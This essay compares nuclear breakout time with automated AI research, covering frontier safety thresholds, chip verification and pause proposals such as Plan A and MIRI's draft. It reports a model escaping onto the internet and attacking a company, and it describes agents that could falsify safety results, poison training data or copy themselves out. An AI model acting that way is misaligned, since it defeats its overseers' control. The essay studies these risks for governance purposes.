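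Official policy explains less than conduct does. Japan and Iran both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and described their programmes as peaceful, but Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003 and secretly built the Fordow enrichment plant, which the United States knew about for three years before revealing it in 2009.

Despite Japan's restraint, some of its officials see military value in the capability. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, said that it had "very great defensive deterrent functions". An unnamed defence official said that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, Japan would begin the process of building nuclear weapons. Joe Biden, as vice president, told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea. Whitlark and Mehta describe Japan's aims as purely civil, but these statements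 better fit Fuhrmann's view that Japan has hedged. Other governments seem willing to tolerate a hedge if they think only a grave threat would lead the country to build weapons.

The remaining factor is trust, which depends a lot on whose interests the capability serves. Ford worries about Iran because it was close to a bomb and because of what its government had done across the Middle East. Ford doesn't see Germany's share in the enrichment company Urenco as a source of instability, and even suggests that Japan's latency may be useful because it could make Xi more cautious. That is a reasonable view for a former American official, but the Chinese government has no reason to share it.

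None of these studies measures how much each explanation contributes, and Japan benefits from all of them at once. Some could also change quickly. If Japan lost confidence in American protection, it would still have the same plutonium and engineers, but other governments would have to reconsider what it might do with them.

### Tolerating some countries and not others

RSIS objects to denying newcomers what Japan already has. That objection is hard to answer from the treaty, which does not divide its non-nuclear members into trusted and untrusted ones. Ford rejects the idea that Article IV gives every country a right to enrich uranium, and argues that wide acceptance of this idea has made latency a bigger problem. If Ford is right, governments can accept a German plant and oppose an Iranian one without denying anybody a right. But there is still no rule that a country could meet to be sure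 others would accept its first plant.

More countries may want enrichment plants. Saudi Arabia showed interest after the 2015 agreement let Iran keep enriching uranium. Whitlark and Mehta suggest that the United States might let a country keep a latent capability in return for giving up weapons, though they admit that nobody could be sure what it would do later. Fuhrmann thinks latency on balance helps prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, since a frightened government can stop short of building a bomb and still gain something. Critics of latent deterrence, such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, feared that rivals all close to a bomb would rush to finish first.

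The charge of arbitrariness is stronger where tolerance depends on being an American ally or having a government Washington likes than where it depends on conduct, because any country can declare its plants, admit inspectors and avoid weapon work. Governments use both standards and rarely say which one decided a case.

Breakout time alone cannot settle such cases, because it shows only how soon a government could act on a decision to build a bomb. Ranking the danger also requires judging how likely that decision is and whether outsiders would notice it. In June 2025, Japan's breakout time was zero and Iran's was about a week, but few governments considered Japan the more urgent danger, because they judged the two countries' intentions differently and had seen Iran conceal more.

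## Whether automated AI research is a comparable capacity

An AI company whose systems can do AI research resembles a country that has an enrichment plant but no weapon. Both have a lawful capacity that they could use to produce something dangerous, perhaps before anyone else could respond, though they may not want to. AI research automation means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, including improving the next AI systems. An AI breakout time would be the time a developer or state needs to go from its present AI capability to a specified dangerous one if it stopped observing limits.

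The case for the comparison starts with how few people now drive AI research. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research suggests that fewer than 100 top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations. A developer with systems as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of systems could help design the next. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers suggest this would speed up progress by a factor of two to 20. Davidson thinks capabilities might even grow a thousandfold in a year. Both figures are forecasts, the first of the pace of progress and the second of growth in capabilities.

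Faster progress would leave less time to deal with every other risk from AI. Developers would have less time to test safeguards, and governments less time to notice systems that could help make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. American negotiators in the Iran talks asked for a breakout time of a year because they had the same worry about warning time.

### Who already treats the capacity as a hazard

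In March 2024 an international group of scientists meeting in Beijing called for a red line against any AI system improving itself without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government policy. It tries to define the danger more precisely by proposing two thresholds.

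A developer crosses Threshold One when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Threshold Two concerns speed. A developer crosses it when AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute (computing power) and little human help, which the paper defines as follows:

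| Part of Threshold Two | Definition |
|---|---|
| Rapidly | Within about a year, for example |
| Catastrophic capabilities | Enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people |
| Little compute | Less than 100 times what leading developers use for training |
| Little human help | A handful of people with generic technical skills |

This comes close to a definition of AI breakout time because it specifies an endpoint, a period and the resources available. The compute limit is generous, though. Few organisations could afford one leading training run, let alone 100, so a system could meet the definition and still be of little use to a thief without large data centres.

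Crossing Threshold One is like having a working enrichment plant, and crossing Threshold Two is like having a short breakout time. A developer could automate most of its research and still improve its systems slowly if something other than labour limited progress. Clymer and colleagues accept that nobody may ever cross Threshold Two. They propose no metric for it because they doubt that anyone could tell in advance whether a steady improvement would continue or level off.

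The paper recommends that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse compute, tell their home governments about new catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. Most such safeguards take more than two years to prepare, according to the paper. If the dangerous improvement takes one year, even a developer that starts preparing as soon as it begins will be too late, so the safeguards have to be ready before the threshold.

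Leading AI companies have written similar thresholds into their safety policies. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The policy names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where this would be dangerous, but for now Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research. Anthropic says this is because AI research suits current systems and is easier to assess, and because faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers.

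Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible main cause.

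Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test because it requires squaring a normal year's gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so one year at double speed must do the same. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

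The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For AI self-improvement, the Critical level includes producing new generations of models five times as fast as before, and keeping this up for several months.

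The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this test comes too late, since about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first. Seven months at five times the normal speed would be enough. It also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outsider had evaluated. These are serious faults in a threshold meant to trigger action. The test is useful for confirming an acceleration but gives poor warning of one, because the faster speed has to last for months before it counts.

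OpenAI already considers part of this capacity present. In November 2026 it rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model High for AI self-improvement and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, as Clymer and colleagues quote it, described the risk as misuse of models that can speed up AI progress, which could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". This is the closest of the three to the language of nuclear policy, since it treats the research capacity as dangerous because of what someone could make with it.

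### The two cases part by part

The table compares a uranium enrichment programme with an AI developer.

| Part | Nuclear case | AI case | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck input | Fissile material | Computing power | Partly: both are scarce and physical, but chips are not used up |
| Converting plant | Centrifuges | AI research systems and the experiments they run | Partly: only the AI plant can improve itself |
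| Stored work | Enriched uranium | Trained models and unpublished methods | Well for saving time, badly for control |
| Finished hazard | A nuclear weapon | An AI system with a specified dangerous capability | Badly: there is no agreed amount |
| Civil use | Reactor fuel | Better AI products and science | Partly: AI research has no natural stopping point |
| Inspector | IAEA, under a treaty | The developer's own staff and outsiders it invites | Badly at present |
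| Owner | Usually a state | Usually a company | Badly, though the difference has some advantages |

Computing power is more like centrifuge capacity than fissile material. AI developers compete for it and can't do without it, as with fissile material, but a chip can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. The amount of computation is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and the time they run, just as the amount of enrichment work is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each and the time they run.

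If chips are part of the plant, AI research has no close counterpart to uranium, though training data may be the nearest. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the need for real-world data will slow AI down considerably. Davidson is less sure that this applies to AI research, because the companies that build the models also produce the relevant data, mainly examples of people doing AI research.

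The capacity for automated AI research most resembles nuclear latency in that past work can be stored. Like a stock of enriched uranium, a trained model is the product of a long and expensive process that its owner doesn't have to repeat. A developer that already has a strong model and unpublished training methods is therefore closer to a dangerous capability than a rival that has the same chips but neither of these.

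Outsiders may not see all of this stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's published measurements show a large improvement in basic training between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal model. In 2025, most researchers interviewed by Transformer thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, since companies attract investors by showing their best work. Davidson warned that this could change once internal systems did most of the research, because a company might then gain more by keeping those systems from rivals.

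### No agreed quantity of capability

A breakout calculation for uranium estimates the time needed to produce 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb, but nobody has defined an equivalent amount of AI capability.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a unit that might help. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of n tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes, the logarithm of perplexity is

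log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. If the score uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

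Mowshowitz supports publishing these scores but points out that they cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and what data it uses, so it is hard to compare models from different companies.

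Even a perfect measure of how well a model predicts would not show the score at which models become dangerous. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A limit set at a given score would therefore be based on a guess about what a model with that score could do.

Breakout estimates have been useful even though the nuclear unit is also a convention, so a measure of automated AI research would not need a perfect unit. But physics determines how much material a bomb needs, and the IAEA and the US Department of Energy disagree about that amount only by a factor of two. Nobody knows of a similar threshold for AI. A regulator could choose a set of tests as the endpoint, but would have to keep checking that passing them still indicated a dangerous capability.

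People can disagree about how to apply even a detailed definition. In July 2026 an OpenAI model found an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Experts disagreed about whether the incident met the written definition of Critical cyber capability in OpenAI's framework, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). One view was that the model might have to exploit a more severe flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network answered that if this incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

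### Software can be copied

Sending enriched uranium abroad leaves Iran with less of it, but a developer that hands over a trained model may still have the original and any number of copies. Inspectors could check the 2015 agreement's cap on Iran's stock by measuring it. A similar cap on trained models would be almost impossible to verify, because a full copy can fit on a small set of disks.

Nuclear safeguards also rely on comparing records with measurements to find missing material, which wouldn't reveal the theft of an AI model because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Clymer and colleagues warn that attackers could use stolen software to build more powerful systems without assembling a team of human researchers. They also describe a possibility with no nuclear counterpart, in which AI agents copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and continue to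 improve themselves. Such agents might become extremely dangerous only after months or years.

Nuclear technology leaks too. A. Q. Khan's network sold weapon designs, and Iran's engineers will remember how to run centrifuges whatever happens to the machines. But someone who buys a design still needs a plant to enrich uranium. Similarly, a thief would need computing power to run a stolen model, and much more to improve it. The thief therefore gets the stored work at once, but not the whole capacity.

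In practice, security therefore has to serve much of the purpose that accounting serves for uranium. Anthropic recommends that developers who cross its research threshold be able to show that even groups backed by the most capable states are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen models. Malicious insiders, including the chief executive, should not be able to do so either. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone.

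### No clear moment of diversion

A plant that makes reactor fuel can stop enriching at 5% uranium-235. To make weapons-grade material, its operators have to rearrange the centrifuges and enrich much further, which on-site inspectors would probably notice. AI research has no such stopping point because developers try to make every generation of models more capable. The same experiments could lead to a better product or a dangerous system.

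The line between peaceful and military work is less clear in the nuclear case than the objection assumes. The Acheson-Lilienthal report found in 1946 that much of the work for the two purposes would be identical, and Iran shortened its breakout time for years through enrichment that was lawful under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2015 negotiators drew a clear line at 3.67% enrichment, which was useful because any higher enrichment was then a violation.

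Regulators could set similar thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's policy has a modest one, which requires its regular risk reports to cover any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That use can be observed without knowing what the company intends. But meeting the threshold only triggers a report, and Anthropic decides whether its own research qualifies.

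AI breakout time therefore depends on limits that mostly don't exist yet. Without an agreed limit, nobody can distinguish a breakout from a developer's ordinary work at full speed, or say when the breakout began. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls continuing to build smarter AI "imperative" while supporting limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Someone would have to define those limits before anyone could identify a breakout.

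### A plant that improves itself

Centrifuges don't design better centrifuges, but an AI system that speeds up AI research would finish sooner than its starting speed suggests.

Suppose that reaching some dangerous capability would take 24 months at today's pace, and that the pace of research keeps doubling. If W is the work in months at today's pace and d is the doubling time, the time needed is

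T = d × log₂(1 + 0.693 × W / d)

These invented figures show how much the answer depends on d:

| The pace of research doubles every | Time to do 24 months' work |
|---|---|
| Never | 24 months |
| 12 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 11½ months |
| 3 months | 8 months |

In the last case, simple division, as for uranium, would overestimate the time by a factor of three, and overestimating is the dangerous direction in which to be wrong. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By* reports that Pachocki has warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in model training as early as 2027.

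The main reply is that compute would limit the acceleration, because researchers have to test their ideas and large experiments need chips and electricity. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort alone would not drive enormous progress. Davidson, who takes the danger of runaway progress much more seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to that scenario, but worries that AI systems might get round the limit by making training and experiments more efficient.

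Mowshowitz quotes a staff member at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow the acceleration but might not stop it.

Breakout time can still be a useful measure when AI research speeds itself up, because a project whose speed changes still takes a certain amount of time. Iran's programme also sped up as its engineers learned to build better centrifuges, but that took years. An AI breakout estimate would go out of date much faster, and a regulator who relied on last year's figure could be badly misled.

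### A hazard without a decision

A country builds a bomb only if its government decides to, which is why other governments' trust in Japan's intentions matters so much. An AI developer could reach a dangerous capability without deciding to, so its good intentions are less reassuring.

OpenAI's Astra model is a partial example of a developer discovering a capability after building it. OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before, from test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach that level. The result was not a complete surprise, because OpenAI had chosen to build a more capable model and had written down the threshold years earlier. Still, OpenAI learned from tests after building the model that it might have crossed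 the threshold, whereas a country doesn't need a test result to learn that it may have built a bomb.

AI systems might also act against their developer's wishes. Under Threshold One, Clymer and colleagues describe agents that could do unauthorised research with compute meant for experiments, falsify safety results or insert dangerous goals into other models' training data. These are possible routes to harm, not forecasts. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for a similar danger, covering systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage.

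This difference makes measuring capability more important, because outsiders can't wait for evidence of a decision. Nuclear analysts watch for explosives tests and expelled inspectors, but an AI developer might approach a dangerous capability unintentionally, while showing no hostility and cooperating fully with everyone. Frequent tests during training would therefore be more useful than attempts to judge the company's motives, though there would still be a delay between a capability appearing and someone finding it.

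### Companies instead of states

In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but Iran did not comply. An AI company would find it much harder to defy its own government, which can inspect it, fine it or forbid it to train a model, so AI is easier to control in this respect than a national nuclear programme. But the home government may want the capability for itself, and other countries could then see the company as part of a state programme. If the government relies on the company to stay ahead of its rivals, it also has a reason to inspect the company less closely.

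A company can also change its commitments more easily than a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it could give no notice. The company issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

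The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but it also shows why a voluntary threshold is a weak substitute for a treaty limit. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

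The gap is just as large for inspectors. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking the systems companies used internally. This is like inspecting uranium only when a country exports it. The internal systems matter most here because they do the research.

Companies have since started to admit outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work in a secure environment on the company's premises. They evaluate its models' alignment (whether the models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes employee interviews and rules on conflicts of interest, and in some ways these assessors may learn more than an IAEA inspector could.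 But they work at OpenAI's invitation, and their evaluations are not an inventory of everything that could shorten a breakout.

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. These logs might eventually provide something closer to nuclear material accounts. Inspectors could check them against the company's use of compute, provided they had the right to see the logs and could trust the AI that analysed them.

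### What can still be counted

Computing power looks like the easiest part of AI research capacity for an inspector to verify. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, housed in data centres that need a great deal of electricity. The largest developers own or rent much of this computing power. Unlike models, chips can't be copied over a network, and an inspector could count them much as IAEA inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges.

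A count of chips would show the most that a developer could do in a given time, but not what it was doing. Developers also use many of their chips to serve customers, and could switch some of them to research. A similar problem arose in the dispute over Iran's stored centrifuges, because the official one-year estimate left out the best of them. Chips that are already running could be reassigned much faster than stored centrifuges could be put into use, so an estimate that counted only a developer's research chips would probably overstate the time needed. Customers might notice a large switch, because the service would become slower or unavailable.

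Dropping safeguards could also free up compute. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin, so a developer that dropped such a system would gain some research capacity on the same day.

A cap on chips would also weaken over time. To get more output from a fixed number of centrifuges, Iran had to build and install better ones, which took years and left evidence. Better software can make existing chips more productive, and an inspector counting chips would not detect the change. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so after two years the same chips could do nine times as much useful work.

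## Proposals to govern AI by breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet, an essay circulated online that modelled an AI pause on the 2015 Iran agreement. Governments would first decide how long it should take to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, then work out which models and how many chips developers could keep. American negotiators followed the same order in the Iran talks. Other proposals set no such target, but they still depend on how long a cheat or a rival would take to reach a dangerous system.

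### A pause set well below the danger

An obvious place to stop AI development is just short of the first dangerous system. The essay's author thinks this is too late, for reasons that can be set out as an argument:

1. Some level of AI capability is gravely dangerous, and governments want nobody to reach it.
2. A violator can start from the best model that the pause allows.
3. Better models speed up AI research, so each step towards the danger takes less time than the step before.
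4. Governments need time to catch a violator and stop the work.
5. A model can therefore be harmless in itself and still leave a violator too close to the danger for anyone to respond in time.

The author concludes that the limit should be low enough that even a skilled, well-funded team would need longer to reach the danger than governments need to respond.

This conclusion is sound, and it restates the warning-time inequality. It would hold even without the third premise, which affects only how far below the danger the limit has to be. Suppose governments want a breakout time of 24 months. If the pace of research never changed, the limit would have to be 24 months' work below the danger, measured at the starting pace. If the pace doubled every 12 months during a breakout, the limit would have to be 52 months' work below it. If the pace doubled every six months, that would rise to 130 months'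 work, or almost 11 years.

The Iran agreement followed the same logic by capping enrichment at 3.67%, far below the level a bomb needs. Uranium enrichment also goes much faster in its last stretch, so the comparison is better than the essay suggests. The essay calls uranium the simpler case on the mistaken assumption that every pound takes the same work to enrich.

The essay proposes a breakout time of at least two to three years for AI that can improve itself without human help or that lets people carry out attacks with biological weapons. It argues that slow-moving institutions need about a year to react and that any estimate of breakout time could be badly wrong. If an estimate of three years turned out to be one, institutions would still have enough time, but an estimate of one year could turn out to be four months.

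Regulators could reach the target breakout time by limiting models, chips or both. In the essay's rough example, allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing the less capable Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The limits would also change with events. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, regulators might order developers to destroy the strongest permitted model. If someone released a powerful model for anyone to download, regulators would lower the cap on chips. The Iran agreement had no such mechanism, and its limits loosened on fixed dates regardless of what its parties had learned.

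The proposal's weak point is its starting position, because in September the author thought developers were only one to two years from AI that fully improves itself. A target breakout time of two to three years would therefore require undoing progress. The essay suggests destroying the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But the best freely downloadable models were only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall those. At the current pace of research, destroying every closed model would raise the breakout time from 12–24 months to about 18–32 months, which reaches the two-year minimum only if the longer forecast is right.

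More recent forecasts make the target harder to meet. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If the forecasts are right, the milestone was at most 13 months away in December 2026, and a violator starting from downloadable models would need at most about 21 months to reach it at full speed.

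Tight limits on chips would therefore have to provide the rest of the breakout time, since a violator with few chips could not work as fast as a leading developer. Engineers would also still know how to train the models after the weights were destroyed, just as Iran's engineers kept what they had learned from running better centrifuges.

### A secret project under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much larger deal, called Plan A. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a race between developers ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced Plan A in July and call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China reach the deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would otherwise have arrived, and delay superintelligence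 until 2040. Developers publish their research, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

Plan A has no target breakout time. Breakout still matters because one side might cheat, so Plan A estimates how many chips a secret project could gather and how fast that project could advance.

They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors would trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in data centres too large to hide and manufacturers' sales records lead to many of the others. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If inspectors could trace the same share then, about 3 million would be untraced, though no single project could collect them all. The group's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5%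 of the world's computing power, or one million H100-equivalents. In the version of the scenario that includes such a project, it has about 500,000.

Smugglers have already moved similar numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. This makes 500,000 a reasonable assumption, though it does not mean a secret project of that size already exists. The smugglers were evading American export controls, not inspectors with access to Chinese data centres, and the chips may be spread among many buyers.

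Plan A predicts that a secret project would advance slowly because computing power drives much of AI progress. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the legal developers have about 200 times as much computing power for it as the secret project. If progress were proportional to computing power, the secret project would need almost 17 years to do what the legal developers could do in a month at full speed.

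The real gap would be much smaller. The legal developers would be holding back under the deal, while the secret project would not. It could also copy whatever they published. One of the plan's authors has estimated how much of the legal developers' progress would leak under three levels of openness:

| Level of openness | Algorithm and data progress that leaks | Model weights that leak | All progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
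|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish nearly all research | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release redacted reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | None |

The figures for all progress are based on the assumption that half of it comes from better algorithms and data, and half from more computing power for training. Plan A chooses the most open arrangement, although that arrangement helps a secret project more than five times as much as the most closed arrangement would. The openness lets outside researchers test safety claims and lets governments see what each other's companies are doing.

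This choice also explains why Plan A, although it is a slowdown, lets the world keep building data centres. Plan A proposes that permitted progress come mainly from more chips, because a cheater can copy a published algorithm but not a hundred million chips. It would also use the extra computing power to run safer but less efficient systems.

More chips also make verification harder. To rule out a hidden project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.75% of a world total of 200 million. If the total grew to two billion, they would have to account for 99.975%.

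The author who estimated the leaks puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the legal developers, or comes close enough to force them to react, at about 20% over the first ten years. That is high for a risk the plan was designed to reduce. The figure is a personal judgment based on estimates of chips, leaks and detection, each of which could be far wrong.

### If the deal collapses

Plan A considers collapse more likely than successful cheating. It gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant.

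If the deal collapsed, the world could be in more danger than if there had never been one. Suppose the number of chips grew tenfold while the deal lasted. If computing power were the only limit, a government that then started racing would finish in a tenth of the time. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal ended, each side could destroy its own data centres before the other seized them. Both would then rely on smaller stores of chips, agreed in advance to preserve the earlier balance of power.

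This would lengthen breakout time when it mattered most, but only if the demolition worked and neither side had a large hidden reserve. The governments would also have to put their most valuable computers next to their main rival, which is a lot to ask. Copies of any models trained during the deal would survive elsewhere, much as most of Iran's enriched uranium survived the bombing of its centrifuges.

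Some readers objected that a pause lets developers who are behind catch up. They argued that if governments had paused frontier development at Claude Mythos, Chinese companies could still have built an equivalent, and nobody could regain a lead because all research would be public. If the pause then collapsed, dozens of developers would be close to superintelligence instead of one or two.

The number of developers matters even if each has the same breakout time. Suppose that, after a collapse, each developer close to a dangerous capability has a 2% chance a year of attempting a breakout, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is then about 6% with three developers and about 45% with thirty.

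Plan A accepts that other developers will catch up with the leaders. It argues that a lead offers little protection, because whoever is ahead in a race probably won't be far ahead or slow down alone for safety. It also favors having many companies at the frontier over one company or government with overwhelming power. It predicts that by 2040, lie detectors and better ways of checking how chips are used will make everyone confident that no secret project exists, and so argues that the leaders would not lose out to one.

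That addresses the worry about cheating better than the worry that the deal will collapse. Better verification in 2040 would not help if the deal failed in 2032, and it could fail openly, without anyone having hidden anything. In that case, the main protection would be the destruction of the data centres.

Keeping a lead may not be possible. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. An American pause could still slow other countries somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to steal or to imitate by training on their outputs.

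Events have also moved faster than the Plan A scenario, in which a deal is signed in 2029. That would be too late if superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, December 2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations on Plan A or a stricter agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

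### Fixed limits and falling compute needs

MIRI, a research group in California, wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Aaron Scher, who helped draft the group's 2025 agreement, explains in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the agreement would have to cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

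MIRI's draft relies on fixed limits. They count operations, the individual calculations that chips perform while training a model.

| What the agreement covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or more | Covered by monitoring |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that would make the agreement harder to verify | Banned |

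The ban starts well below the current frontier. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers could not train larger ones.

The limit on clusters makes the limit on training easier to enforce. An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice developers might get 40% of that. A group with 15 of these chips, one fewer than the agreement covers, would reach 10²² operations in about 19 days but would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴. Small laboratories could therefore work without inspection and still be far from able to complete a banned training run.

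The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If D is the number of operations a dangerous model would take with today's methods, g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and R is the number of operations a hidden cluster performs in a year, then the time needed for the training run after n years is

T = D / (gⁿ × R)

The table shows this calculation for a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s. The calculation assumes that training a dangerous model today would take 10²⁷ operations, a figure invented for the example because nobody knows the true one. The middle column uses the rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year.

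| Years after the limits begin | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency rises by half every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 2 | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 5 weeks | 19 months |
| 6 | 4 days | 8 months |

The chips are the same in every row. At the faster rate, a stash that was almost useless at the start could, after four years, produce a dangerous model in little more than a month. After a little over six years, training a dangerous model would take fewer than 10²⁴ operations, so the size limit would no longer ban it. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but to match a threefold yearly improvement they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to 10²² in just over four years.

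The limits on research are therefore essential to the draft. Slowing the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold would extend breakout time in the fourth year from five weeks to 19 months. But a ban on research is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can develop an idea on paper or test it on a small cluster.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued over how far such a ban should go. One predicted that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing advanced methods. A member of the project's team replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, each could secretly use it. Restricting publication would then reduce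 the number of possible violators but leave the two most capable.

How urgent this is depends on how much algorithmic progress requires large-scale computing. One participant in the discussion claimed that about 90% of it does. If so, a cap on chips would also slow efficiency gains, and the right-hand column of the table would be more accurate. If important advances can come from small experiments, the fixed limits would need frequent revision.

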